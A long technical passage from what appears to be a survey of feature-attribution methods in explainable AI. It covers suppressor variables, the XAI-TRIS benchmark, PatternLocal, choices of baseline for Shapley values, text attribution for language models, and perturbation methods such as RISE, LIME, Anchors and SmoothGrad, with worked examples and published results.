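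Some researchers have tried to restore the difference by using the simplest LRP rule in the dense layers and a positive rule below them. On VGG-16, this changed how strongly the map highlighted each region but not the details within it. Sixt and colleagues concede that a map without class information may be good enough for some tasks. In brain scans of Alzheimer's patients, for instance, small local features can indicate the disease, and the scans contain little conflicting evidence.

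*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposes instead that the maps represent the input information the network uses, rather than a score for each part of the input. It points out that these methods have helped people find spurious correlations, and criticises earlier theories for explaining known behaviour without predicting anything new. If this interpretation is right, the maps are more useful than Sixt and colleagues suggest. But a map that is nearly the same for two classes still cannot show why the network preferred one of them.

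### Suppressor variables

A method can depend on the network as it should and still highlight a feature that has no statistical link to the target. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable if the model uses it to cancel noise in other features, as it does with the second sensor. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure rises with age, a model that predicts the disease may have to use age to correct the blood pressure reading.

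In the simulations of *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), methods as different as LIME, SHAP and LRP all failed to reject suppressors. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, then derived formulas for what popular methods do in a problem with two features. As in Haufe and colleagues' example with two channels, only the first feature differs between the classes, and the noise in the two is correlated. If the noise has standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c, the best linear classifier weights the features in the ratio

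1 : −c·s₁/s₂.

With variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the ratio of the weights is 1 to −1.01, so the suppressor's weight is slightly larger in magnitude than that of the only informative feature. Wilming and colleagues found that most of the methods they studied give the suppressor a nonzero score. In their 2026 summary, Haufe and colleagues list gradients, Integrated Gradients, LRP, LIME and Shapley values among these methods, but add that the result for Shapley values may depend on the value function.

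The list also includes pixel flipping, the kind of test that Kindermans and colleagues ran with patches. Removing a suppressor harms the prediction, so such a test gives higher scores to methods that assign relevance to suppressors. It is therefore a poor check on whether PatternAttribution filters them out.

### The XAI-TRIS benchmark

A fair test needs data in which the informative features are known. In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) built such a benchmark from small images, with one linear and three non-linear classification problems. In *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) generated 40,000 images of 64×64 pixels for three of the four problems. Each image contains one or two tetrominoes, the four-square shapes from the game Tetris, under a layer of noise.

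- In the linear problem, a T near the top left indicates one class and an L near the bottom right the other.
- In the XOR problem, both shapes are always present, and each can be brighter or darker than the background. The class depends on whether they match.
- In the rigid problem, the T or L can appear anywhere, in any of four rotations.

The ground truth is the set of pixels covered by the shapes. In the linear problem it includes the positions of both the T and the L, because the absence of a T is as informative as the presence of an L. The noise is either white, which is independent from pixel to pixel, or correlated, which is smooth. With correlated noise, background pixels share noise with the pixels under a shape. The background pixels are then suppressors, because a network can use them to subtract the shared noise.

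Clark and colleagues found that popular methods often did no better on the XAI-TRIS benchmark than random scores or edge filters. An edge filter does not use the network, so it cannot explain it. A high score on XAI-TRIS therefore shows that a method finds the informative pixels, but only a randomisation test shows whether it needs the network to do so. Gjølbye and colleagues also report that PatternNet and PatternAttribution have shown weaknesses on the non-linear problems.

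### PatternLocal

Gjølbye and colleagues' own method, PatternLocal, applies the pattern formula in the neighbourhood of one input. It has four steps.

1. Choose the features, which may be single pixels or larger patches.
2. Fit a linear surrogate to the network around the input, for example with LIME, which runs the network on randomly altered copies. The result is a weight vector w.
3. Compute the surrogate's output ỹ = w·x for the training examples, and give more weight to examples that lie close to the input.
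4. Regress each feature on ỹ. The coefficients are the explanation.

The formula for the last step is

a = cov[x, ỹ] / (var[ỹ] + λ),

where the covariance and variance use the weights from step 3, and λ is a small constant that stabilises the result when few examples are nearby. Apart from λ and the weighting, this is the pattern formula from brain imaging. Gjølbye and colleagues use the surrogate's output instead of the true label because a regression on the label would describe the task and leave out the network.

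Their XOR example has two hidden quantities, s₁ and s₂, and a disturbance d, all independent. The model sees three features,

x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d, x₃ = d,

and must report whether s₁ and s₂ have the same sign. It can do so by computing (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), which equals s₁s₂. The third feature is a suppressor.

If s₁ = 2, s₂ = 1 and d = 1, the input is (3, 0, 1). The gradient of the product at this point is (1, 2, 1), which gives the suppressor as much weight as the first feature. A surrogate with these weights returns x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ = s₁ + 2s₂. The disturbance cancels, so the third feature has no covariance with the surrogate's output. If s₁ and s₂ have variance 1, the first and second features have covariances of 1 and 2 with the output, and the explanation is proportional to (1, 2, 0).

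This exact zero depends on the covariance over all the data. Restricting the calculation to nearby examples changes the covariance, and for a very small neighbourhood PatternLocal returns the surrogate's weights. If d also has variance 1 and the examples are weighted by a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the scores are proportional to (7, 11, 2), which is much better than (1, 2, 1) but still gives the suppressor a nonzero score. In a simulation with 2,500 examples, Gjølbye and colleagues found that PatternLocal gave the suppressor an average score of almost zero, while LIME, KernelSHAP and the gradient all gave it substantial scores.

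On XAI-TRIS, PatternLocal clearly outperformed the other methods in the XOR problem and in the rigid problem with white noise. As Gjølbye and colleagues increased the share of correlated noise in the XOR problem, PatternLocal stayed stable while every other method got worse. In the rigid problem with correlated noise, it beat the other explanation methods but did no better than the edge filters. Correlated noise is smooth and contains few edges, so a filter can easily find the sharp outline of a tetromino.

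A second benchmark used brain scans with artificial lesions, which have blurred boundaries. The next table gives some results. The distance measures how far one would have to move the scores to match the true lesions, so lower is better. The last two columns count only regions with scores above 0.9, out of a maximum of 1.

| Method | Distance, all regions | Distance, top regions | Share of score outside lesions, top regions |
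|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.102 | 83% |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.196 | 98% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.101 | 0.166 | 54% |
| Laplace edge filter | 0.131 | 0.185 | 100% |

PatternLocal did worse than Integrated Gradients and the edge filter when all regions counted. It had the smallest distance among the top regions, but most of its score in those regions lay outside the lesions. Integrated Gradients placed more of its score inside the lesions on average, although the share varied greatly from scan to scan.

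Gjølbye and colleagues tuned each method's settings to match the known answers on separate validation images. This also favoured PatternLocal, which had several settings to tune, over the gradient and Guided Backpropagation, which had none. Such tuning isn't possible when explaining a real diagnosis, because there are no known answers to match.

PatternLocal also needs training examples that are similar to the input and aligned, so that a given pixel shows the same part of the scene in each. Medical scans are often aligned because technicians take them from standard positions. In ordinary photographs, the pixel that shows a dog's ear in one picture may show grass in the next, in which case a covariance across pictures means little.

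### Concept directions inside a network

The difference between filters and patterns also matters for the activations inside a network. Researchers often look for a direction in a layer that represents a concept, such as "striped". They collect examples with and without the concept, train a linear classifier (a probe) on the layer's activations, and use its weight vector as the direction. But this vector is a filter, so it may give weight to units that only help to cancel noise. Haufe and colleagues (2026) note that concept-based explanations share the limitations of feature attribution.

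Pahde and colleagues proposed pattern-based concept vectors as an alternative. For a concept that is either present or absent, the pattern is the difference between the average activations with and without the concept, divided by the difference between the two labels. If two units behave like the two sensors, with the concept in place of the quantity of interest, the probe has the direction (1, −1) and the pattern has the direction (1, 0). The pattern is the better direction for strengthening the concept in the network, because moving the activations along (1, −1) also changes a unit that doesn't represent the concept.

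The averages also have a weakness, because they include whatever else appears with the concept in the examples. If most of the striped animals stand on grass, part of the direction will represent grass.

### Whether a suppressor deserves credit

Haufe and colleagues argue in their 2026 paper that crediting suppressors defeats the purposes of explanations. A radiologist who sees a highlighted area that has nothing to do with cancer might reject a sound model. A doctor looking for a way to help a patient might pick a variable that has no effect on the outcome. In hiring, a nonzero score for an applicant's sex could mean that the model discriminates, or that it subtracts an effect of sex from another feature so that its output no longer depends on sex. The paper proposes a minimum requirement, the statistical association property, under which a method may give a feature a nonzero score only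 if the feature is statistically associated with the target.

One objection is that the model does use the suppressor, since setting the second reading in the two-sensor example to zero changes the output from 1 to 3. An engineer who saw a score of zero might conclude that the sensor is unnecessary and unplug it. Haufe and colleagues accept that a developer may want to know every feature a model uses, and that most attribution methods aim to identify these features. But they question what it means to "use" a feature when the model's output is statistically independent of it.

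Both sides describe the two-sensor model correctly, but they have different changes in mind. If the disturbance that the sensors measure grows from 2 to 3, both readings rise, to (4, 3), and the output is still 1. If only the second reading changes to 3, as happens when a sensor breaks or an explanation method masks a feature, the output falls to 0. Whether it is a mistake to credit the suppressor therefore depends on which change the user wants to know about. Sarpong and Commey similarly say that attribution failures in general occur when people use a method to answer a question it was not designed for.

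Taken literally, the statistical association property is also too strict. In the XOR example, neither x₁ nor x₂ alone gives any information about whether s₁ and s₂ have the same sign. The property would therefore forbid a nonzero score for any of the three features, even though x₁ and x₂ are informative together. Individual features are also uninformative alone in the XOR problem in XAI-TRIS, but its ground truth sensibly counts the pixels of both shapes. The property is also not sufficient, since a method could satisfy it by giving every feature a score of zero.

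For a linear model, a user with access to training data can report both the filter and the pattern instead of choosing between them. An engineer can see from the filter that the model will fail if either sensor breaks, and a scientist can see from the pattern where to look for the quantity.

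## How parts of an input are removed

Most networks cannot run with features missing, so v(S) depends on what replaces them. For example, computing v(S) for the first of two sensors alone requires choosing what the network receives in place of the second sensor's reading. Covert and colleagues list 14 ways to make this choice, most of which use either fixed replacements or an average over many replacements.

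### Baselines and averages

The simplest choice is a fixed baseline r, such as an all-grey image. The features in S keep their values x_S, and all the others take their values from r:

v(S) = f(x_S, r_rest).

In the two-sensor example, the readings are (3, 2) and the model subtracts the second from the first. With a baseline of zero, v is 3 − 0 = 3 for the first sensor alone and 0 − 2 = −2 for the second alone. With a baseline of 1 for both sensors, the values are 2 and −1. Zero isn't always a neutral baseline, because in many images it means black, and replacing a black cat's pixels with black doesn't remove the cat.

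The marginal average uses replacements from the data instead. The user takes the missing values from a randomly chosen example, runs the network, and averages the output over many such runs. The draw ignores the values of the kept features:

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)].

The conditional average uses only replacements that fit the kept values:

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

Suppose the quantity of interest y and the disturbance e are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The second sensor then reads 0 on average, so the marginal average for the first sensor alone is 3 − 0 = 3. The conditional average instead uses the second sensor's expected reading given that the first reads 3. The first reading is the sum of y and e, which have equal variance, so each accounts for half of it on average. The second sensor registers only e, so its expected reading is 1.5, and v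 is 3 − 1.5 = 1.5. If only the second sensor's reading of 2 is known, the first sensor's expected reading is also 2, because y averages 0, so v is 2 − 2 = 0.

| Sensors kept | Zero baseline | Marginal average | Conditional average |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| first | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| second | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| both | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The conditional values are the best estimates of y from the available readings. The second sensor's reading alone gives no information about y, so the value is the same as with no sensors. But when the first reading is known, adding the second changes the estimate from 1.5 to 1, so Shapley values based on this column would give the suppressor a nonzero score.

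The zero baseline and the marginal average give the same value here only because the model is linear and zero is the mean of both readings. If the model returned the square of the difference, v for the first sensor alone would be 9 with the zero baseline, 10 with the marginal average and 2.75 with the conditional average. Covert and colleagues show that the marginal and conditional averages are equal if the features are independent, and that a baseline of mean values gives the same result if the model is also linear. These conditions rarely hold for the models people want to explain.

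Some popular ways of replacing features don't fully remove them. Blurring part of a photograph, for example, leaves large shapes such as mountains visible, so the model's output still depends on the pixels that were supposed to be removed.

### Features the model never reads

Lundberg and Lee defined their explanation method, SHAP, with the conditional average, but approximated it with the marginal average, which is easier to compute. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the method should be defined with the marginal average instead.

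Their example is a model with two inputs that returns the first and ignores the second, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. In the data, both inputs are always equal, and they are 0 or 1 equally often. For the input (1, 1), the average output is ½ when neither input is kept. If only the second input is kept, the conditional average rises to 1, because the first input must then be 1 as well. The second input therefore gets credit although the model never uses it. The marginal average stays at ½, so the second input gets no credit.

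Janzing and colleagues support the marginal average with a causal argument. They distinguish a feature of the world, such as a person's age, from the number entered into the program. Features of the world may influence one another in unknown ways, but inside the program the inputs determine the output, and anyone can set one input without changing the others. The marginal average is the expected output after such an intervention. The conditional average is the expected output after observing a feature's value, so it includes the effects of other features that tend to accompany that value.

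The same thing happens with real data. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) describes a linear model trained on health records of 25,535 people to predict death within five years. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. When body mass index was included in a conditional explanation, it received credit and the scores of the other features shrank. The explanation therefore depended on which unused features were listed, even though the model stayed the same.

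If a bank leaves a sensitive feature out of its model, the model may still rely on it indirectly through other features. Chen and colleagues also point out that a conditional explanation can reveal this, though a simple analysis of correlations can too.

### Unrealistic inputs

The main objection to marginal averages is that computing them requires running the model on inputs that would never occur. If the first sensor reads 3 and a random draw gives −2 for the second, y would have to be 5, which is extremely unlikely for a standard normal variable. The linear model still returns 5, but a neural network has had no training on such inputs, and its output for them may be meaningless. A fixed baseline has the same problem.

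In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020), Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues tested whether this leads to wrong explanations. They generated 10,000 data points with 20 features each. In normal points, every feature was a noisy reading of the same hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the 1 percent that were outliers, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. A standard outlier detector classified every point correctly. A correct explanation of an outlier should give the five highest scores to those five features. With marginal averages, a quarter of the explanations were wrong when there was little noise, and two thirds were wrong at the highest noise level. Conditional averages produced far fewer errors.

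The marginal averages failed because they mix features from different points, and the mixed features no longer agree with each other. The detector therefore classified the masked inputs as outliers even when the kept features were normal. The test favors the conditional average, since the researchers knew the exact distribution of the data and could sample from it directly. But it shows that unrealistic inputs can spoil an explanation even when the model makes no mistakes on real ones.

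Conditional and marginal explanations also differ when two models agree on all real data. Suppose a third sensor always shows the same reading as the second. One model subtracts the second reading from the first, and another subtracts the third from the first. The two models always have the same predictions and conditional explanations. Their marginal explanations differ because credit goes to whichever of the two matching sensors the model uses.

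Frye and colleagues found a case like this in census data. They trained a network to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, then trained it further to reduce its response to the entry for sex. The new network was equally accurate and made the same prediction for 98.5 percent of the people. The average marginal score for sex fell to zero, but the conditional explanations of the two networks remained similar. Frye and colleagues conclude that the marginal score hid a bias that was still present. Under Janzing and colleagues' argument, however, the score of zero would be correct, because the new network no longer responds to that entry. In general, when an explanation depends on unrealistic inputs, someone can manipulate it by changing the model's behaviour on those inputs while barely changing its predictions on real data.

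### Choosing between the averages

Chen and colleagues argue that the choice of removal method depends on whether the user wants to learn about the model or about the world, and give an example of each.

In one experiment, researchers trained a model on loan data to predict whether borrowers would default. They ranked each applicant's features by their scores and replaced up to ten of them, one after another, with the average value. The predicted risk fell much faster when the ranking came from marginal averages. This is useful to a rejected applicant who wants to know what would change the bank's decision. However, the result was almost certain in advance, because the model's log odds were linear, and for a linear model a feature's marginal score is exactly the change from replacing that feature with its average.

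To test how well explanations describe the world, one experiment used measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients. A drug response was simulated as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. The model fitted to this data was a lasso, a linear model that tends to select one feature from a correlated group and ignore the others. Ranking the genes by conditional averages recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal averages, because the conditional scores spread credit to correlated genes that the lasso had ignored. Another linear model, the elastic net, spreads credit across correlated genes by itself. Marginal averages on that model worked about as well and took seconds to prepare, compared with six hours for the conditional calculation.

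A scientist may do better to choose a suitable model than to use the explanation to correct for an unsuitable one. Chen and colleagues consider the marginal average better for most uses of explanation methods, because people usually want to explain the model itself.

Covert and colleagues favour the conditional average because, if v(S) is supposed to be the model's prediction given only the features in S, it is the only choice that obeys the laws of probability for the real distribution of the data. This argument depends on wanting v(S) to be such a prediction, and Janzing and colleagues do not want that.

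Researchers still disagree about how to remove parts of an input. In *A Detailed Survey of Machine Learning Interpretability through Feature Interactions*, Enouen and Liu write that confusion between the model and the data has caused many unnecessary debates. They also warn against reading explanations as causal claims about the world. Conditional averages do not avoid that problem, because a gene can be an excellent predictor of a drug response through its correlation with another gene that causes the response.

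### Estimating the conditional average

The conditional average is difficult to compute because it requires knowing how the missing features are distributed for every possible set of kept features. Searching the data for examples with the same kept values is enough when there are a few yes-or-no features, but an exact match may not exist when features are continuous.

Frye and colleagues tried two solutions. One trains a generative model, which learns to produce realistic values for missing features, and then averages the network's output over those values. The other trains a second network to predict the original network's output directly from masked inputs. Its training minimises

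E[(f(x) − g(x_S))²],

where g is the second network and the average covers both the examples and the sets of kept features. The best guess under squared error is the mean, so a perfectly trained g returns the conditional average.

They used this squared error to compare the methods on real data. For ten yes-or-no questions about drug use, they could compute the exact conditional average from matching examples. Its error was 0.0436, compared with 0.0441 for the second network, 0.0536 for the generative model and 0.0634 for the marginal average. On images of handwritten digits, the errors were 0.0121 for the second network, 0.0257 for the generative model and 0.0448 for the marginal average. The conditional average minimises this error by definition, so these figures show how well each method approximates it but don't show which average is better.

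The second network also needed about a tenth as many model evaluations as the generative model to reach the same precision. But it works for only one model and has to be retrained whenever that model is. The generative model depends only on the data, so it can be used with many networks.

### Removing words

In the table for "not bad film", we assumed that a model can score any subset of the words. To score a subset, the user can either delete the other words or replace them with a mask token, a special placeholder symbol.

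*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) removes words by replacing them with mask tokens. In its example, "Her acting never fails to impress", masking "never" changes the sentiment score from positive to negative. A mask keeps the other words in their positions and indicates that something is missing. Some language models are trained to fill in masked words, but for models without such training, the mask is an unfamiliar input.

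*llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) instead deletes the missing parts and builds a new prompt from what is left. This works with any language model, but it can change the meaning of the remaining words. Deleting "not" from "not bad film" leaves "bad film", an ordinary phrase with the opposite meaning, and deleting "bad" leaves "not film", which hardly anyone would write. If no words remain, the model receives an empty string and can still reply, so v for the empty set need not be zero.

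In text, a marginal average would fill the gap in "not … film" with words from random reviews, and a conditional average would fill it with words that fit the phrase.

### Turning generated text into a number

A sentiment model returns a score, but a chatbot returns text, and v(S) must be a number. One solution is to keep the model's original answer and measure how likely the model would be to give it again after part of the prompt is removed. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assign a probability to each possible next token. If the original answer consists of the tokens t₁ to t_T, then

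v(S) = (1/T) · Σ log p(t_k | masked prompt, t₁, …, t_{k−1}).

The value is the average log probability of the answer's tokens, which Kang and colleagues call the negative log-perplexity. If the answer has two tokens, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5 given the full prompt, the value is −0.46. If removing a word lowers the second probability to 0.1, the value falls to −1.26, so the word made the answer more likely.

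The calculation requires probabilities that many commercial services don't provide for an answer of the user's choice. Naudot and colleagues use a method that needs only text. The model generates a new answer to each masked prompt. A separate model then converts the new answer and the original into vectors, called embeddings, which are meant to be close together when texts have similar meanings. The value v(S) is the cosine similarity of the two vectors.

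These measures can disagree. If the model replaces "influenza" with "the flu", the probability of the original wording may fall sharply while the similarity stays high. Similarity can also stay high when it shouldn't, for example if two long answers differ only in the name of the disease.

### Random decoding

Language models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so the same prompt can produce different answers. With the similarity measure, v(S) can therefore change each time the model runs. The probability of a fixed answer doesn't vary this way, because computing it doesn't require generating any text.

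Naudot and colleagues examined what this does to three guarantees of Shapley values:

- The scores add up to the difference between v for the full prompt and v for the empty one.
- Features with identical effects receive identical scores.
- A feature that never changes the output receives zero.

The first guarantee fails if the model produces a new answer each time the calculation needs v(S). If we add the words of a two-word prompt in order, the first word's score is v(first) − v(none), and the second word's is v(both) − v(first). The two copies of v(first) cancel in the sum, which leaves v(both) − v(none). But if the model's answer to the first word alone has a similarity of 0.6 in one run and 0.7 in the next, the copies don't cancel and the sum is too low by 0.1. Shapley values combine many such differences, so many of these errors can remain.

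Naudot and colleagues find that the other two guarantees still hold, but only conditionally. If a word never changed v in the runs, its score is zero. This guarantee is of little practical help because random answers make v change from run to run, so even a word that the model ignores will rarely meet the condition.

The remedy is to store the first result for each set of features and reuse it whenever the calculation needs v(S) again. All three guarantees then hold. For ten features, this also reduces the number of runs from 10,240 to 1,024. However, the scores now describe one random set of answers, and Naudot and colleagues warn that users may think the model is less random than it is. Repeating the whole procedure can give different scores that also add up correctly.

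Averaging several answers for each set reduces the noise. Naudot and colleagues point out that this alone doesn't make the scores add up, because two averages of the same v(S) can still differ. Storing and reusing the averages would solve this but require more runs, which take especially large amounts of computation for models that generate long chains of reasoning before they answer.

In a small experiment, Naudot and colleagues gave gpt-4.1-mini lists of four to ten symptoms and asked for the most likely disease. They compared each method's scores with Shapley values computed from fresh answers. Scores from stored answers matched the Shapley values most consistently, while removing one symptom at a time gave less stable agreement. The experiment used a single model with little randomness in its answers. The reference scores were also random, so even a perfect method would not have matched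 them exactly.

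## Explanations fitted to random perturbations

A photograph divided into 40 patches has about a trillion masked versions, so practical methods run the model on a small selection of them. The methods differ in how they choose the masked versions and how they turn the model's outputs into an explanation.

### Occlusion

Occlusion, which removes one feature at a time, gives feature i the score

aᵢ = v(all features) − v(all features except i),

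so d features require d + 1 model evaluations. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus used it to check whether a classifier really locates an object or relies on its surroundings. To produce a heat map, the grey square moves across the whole image in fixed steps, as *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes. Small steps give a finer map but cost more. In an image of 224×224 pixels, a square of 64×64 pixels that moves in steps of 8 has 441 positions.

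Occlusion can miss evidence that appears more than once. Suppose a photograph shows two dogs, each in its own patch, and the "dog" score is 1 if at least one dog is visible and 0 otherwise. Covering either dog alone leaves the score at 1, so occlusion assigns each dog an importance of zero.

### RISE

Covering several parts at once avoids this problem. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) blacks out random parts of an image many times and gives each pixel the average class score of the masked images in which it was visible. Masked images that show either dog always score 1. If each patch is visible half the time, images that show a given patch of background score 0.75 on average, because both dogs are hidden in a quarter of them. The pixels of both dogs therefore get higher values than the background.

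RISE needs only an image and access to the network's output:

1. Draw a grid of 7×7 cells and set each cell to 0 or 1 with equal probability.
2. Enlarge the grid to slightly more than the size of the image, with smooth transitions between cells, and crop it at a random position. The result is a mask M.
3. Multiply the image by the mask, which darkens some regions, and run the network.
4. After N repetitions, compute the score of each pixel p as

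S(p) = (1 / (N·E[M])) · Σ f(x ⊙ Mᵢ)·Mᵢ(p).

E[M] is the average value of the mask, here ½. The coarse grid keeps the number of possible masks manageable and avoids scattered black pixels, which can change a network's output unpredictably.

Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks per image for VGG-16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50, another image network. In one photograph of sheep, ResNet-50 also predicted "cow", and RISE attributed that prediction to a black sheep. The researchers suspect that the training data contained few black sheep.

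The scores are meaningful only relative to one another. For "not bad film", with each word kept half the time, RISE gives 0.5 to "not" and −0.5 to both "bad" and "film". "Film" has no effect on the output, so its score is the average output over all masks, −0.5, rather than zero.

To compare methods, Petsiuk and colleagues degraded ImageNet photographs much as Kindermans and colleagues did, starting with the highest-scoring pixels. The deletion score is the area under the curve of the class probability as pixels are removed, so lower is better. The insertion score comes from the reverse procedure, restoring pixels to a blurred image, so higher is better. The table gives the results for ResNet-50. Unlike the other methods, Grad-CAM needs access to the network's internals.

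| Method | Model evaluations per image | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1, plus a backward pass | 0.123 | 0.677 |
| Occlusion | about 440 | 0.142 | 0.662 |
| LIME | 1,000 | 0.122 | 0.694 |
| RISE | 8,000 | 0.108 | 0.727 |

RISE did best, but it ran the network eight times as often as LIME. The deletion test also favours RISE somewhat, because both black out pixels. Petsiuk and colleagues acknowledge that RISE takes a lot of computation, and note that random sampling leaves noise in some maps, especially when the objects in a picture differ in size.

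### LIME

RISE averages the outputs directly. LIME, introduced by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, instead fits a linear surrogate to them and uses its coefficients as the scores. It works as follows:

1. Divide the input into features that a person can understand, such as words or superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels.
2. Draw N random masks. Removed superpixels become grey, and removed words disappear.
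3. Run the model on each masked input z.
4. Give each masked input the weight π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original input x. The kernel width σ determines how quickly the weight falls with distance.
5. Select at most K features, and choose the coefficients of the surrogate g that minimise

Σ π(z)·(f(z) − g(z′))².

Here z′ is the mask, with a 1 for each kept feature and a 0 for each removed one. The limit K keeps the explanation short enough to read.

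Each explanation requires N model evaluations. With N = 5,000, explaining a prediction from 1,000 decision trees took less than three seconds on a laptop in 2016, but a prediction from the image network Inception took about ten minutes.

In one example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a classifier sorted online posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94 percent accuracy. LIME showed that it relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting", which the accuracy figure alone did not reveal. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were in the "Atheism" class.

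Ribeiro and colleagues also point out that some behaviour cannot be explained with the chosen features. If a model labels sepia photographs "retro", removing individual superpixels won't reveal the reason. A linear surrogate may also fit poorly if the model is highly non-linear near the input. They suggest measuring how well the surrogate reproduces the model's outputs and showing the result to the user.

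Later work derived what LIME computes when it uses many samples. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* finds that the explanation is linear in the model, so the scores for the sum of two models are the sums of the two models' scores. For smooth image models, *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) finds that LIME's scores resemble Integrated Gradients scores summed within each superpixel.

### A linear surrogate for "not bad film"

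The three-word example has only eight masks, so we can fit a surrogate to all of them without sampling. With equal weights, each word's coefficient is the average output when the word is present minus the average when it is absent:

- "not": 0.5 − (−1.5) = 2
- "bad": −0.5 − (−0.5) = 0
- "film": −0.5 − (−0.5) = 0

The starting value is −1.5, so the surrogate predicts −1.5 + 2 = 0.5 for the full phrase, but the model returns 2. The model's outputs have variance 3.25 and the surrogate's predictions have variance 1, so R² is 1/3.25, or about 0.31.

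The surrogate gives "bad" a weight of zero even though the word always changes the output. "Bad" lowers the output by 3 when "not" is absent and raises it by 3 when "not" is present, so the two effects cancel. Each of the surrogate's predictions is off by 1.5, too low when both words are present or both are absent, and too high when only one is present. More samples would not help, because the fit already uses every possible mask. Reducing the error requires a term for the two words together, which some later surrogates include.

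LIME would also give more weight to masks that remove fewer words. The results below use the weight exp(−k/σ²), where k is the number of words removed.

| Kernel width σ | "not" | "bad" | "film" | Prediction for the full phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| very large | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 3.4 | 1.4 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 4.9 | 2.9 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 0.25 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 0 | 2.0 |

As the kernel narrows, the scores approach the occlusion scores of +5, +3 and 0. The surrogate then predicts the full phrase correctly, but it also predicts −6 for an empty input, where the model returns 0. The scores therefore measure the effect of removing one word when the kernel is narrow, and a word's average effect over all masks when it is wide. No width gives "bad" a negative score, even though "bad" is the most negative word on its own.

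### Anchors

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018), by the inventors of LIME, describes a similar problem in a sentiment model. LIME gave "not" a positive score in a sentence with "not bad", which could lead a reader to expect the same effect in "not good". The paper therefore replaces the scores with a rule called an anchor, a set of features that almost guarantees the prediction however the rest of the input changes. For "This movie is not bad", the anchor is "not" and "bad" together.

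Two numbers describe a rule A. Its precision is the share of altered inputs satisfying the rule that keep the original prediction, and its coverage is the share of all altered inputs that satisfy the rule:

prec(A) = P(f(z) = f(x) | z satisfies A),

cov(A) = P(z satisfies A).

The method looks for the rule with the greatest coverage among those whose precision is at least τ with high confidence. Ribeiro and colleagues set τ to 0.95.

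To see how the search works, suppose that in the three-word example the prediction is "positive" whenever v is above zero, and all eight masks are equally likely.

| Rule | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| no condition | 0.25 | 1 |
| "film" present | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| "not" present | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "bad" present | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "not" and "bad" present | 1 | 0.25 |

The search starts without conditions and repeatedly adds the condition that raises precision most. It first adds either "not" or "bad", which raise precision equally, and then adds the other. The rule then meets the threshold, so the search stops. The rule preserves the combination that the linear surrogate lost, but it doesn't show how much either word contributed. Sarpong and Commey therefore place Anchors at the boundary of attribution methods.

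For real text, Anchors replaces the words outside the rule with random words of the same part of speech, favoring those with similar meanings. The number of model evaluations isn't fixed, and the search reduces it by sampling mainly from the candidate rules that could still turn out to be the best. Still, ruling out a precision below 0.95 with 95 percent confidence takes 59 sampled inputs for a single rule, even if all of them keep the prediction. Rules that sometimes fail need more, and each step of the search compares several candidates. The Alan Turing Institute lists the amount of computation as a limitation, and adds that the search may find no rule if the required precision is too high. *MAnchors* (2025) speeds up the search by storing rules and adapting them to new inputs.

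Anchors can also expose odd behaviour. Ribeiro and colleagues asked a model which animal was in a photograph, and it answered "dog". The anchor was the word "What", and the model gave the same answer to "What toenail is paired in this flowchart?" In their user study, people predicted a model's behaviour more accurately and with less effort from anchors than from linear explanations.

### SmoothGrad

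Random perturbation can also improve gradients. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) suspected that gradient maps look noisy because the gradient fluctuates over distances too small to matter. For example, the function f(x) = x + 0.1·sin(100x) never differs from x by more than 0.1, but its gradient swings between −9 and 11. Averaging the gradient over nearby points gives a value close to 1, which describes the overall trend much better.

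SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input n times, computes the gradient for each noisy copy, and averages the results:

SG(x) = (1/n) · Σ ∇f(x + εᵢ), where εᵢ is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

Each copy requires a forward and a backward pass. Smilkov and colleagues recommend a σ of 10 to 20 percent of the range of pixel values, and saw little change beyond 50 copies. On 200 images, they found the maps clearer than those of the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, but they judged only by eye, and a clearer map isn't necessarily more accurate. *AdaptGrad* (2024) points out that the added noise can push pixels outside the valid range, and estimates that this causes up to 12.6 percent noise in a map.

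### Why repeated runs of LIME differ

LIME draws new random masks each time it runs, so its scores can change between runs. In *GLIME*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) explained the same image twice, with 16,384 masks each time, and the two lists of highest-scoring features had a Jaccard index below 0.4. This index is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of 20 features with an index of 0.4 share about 11.

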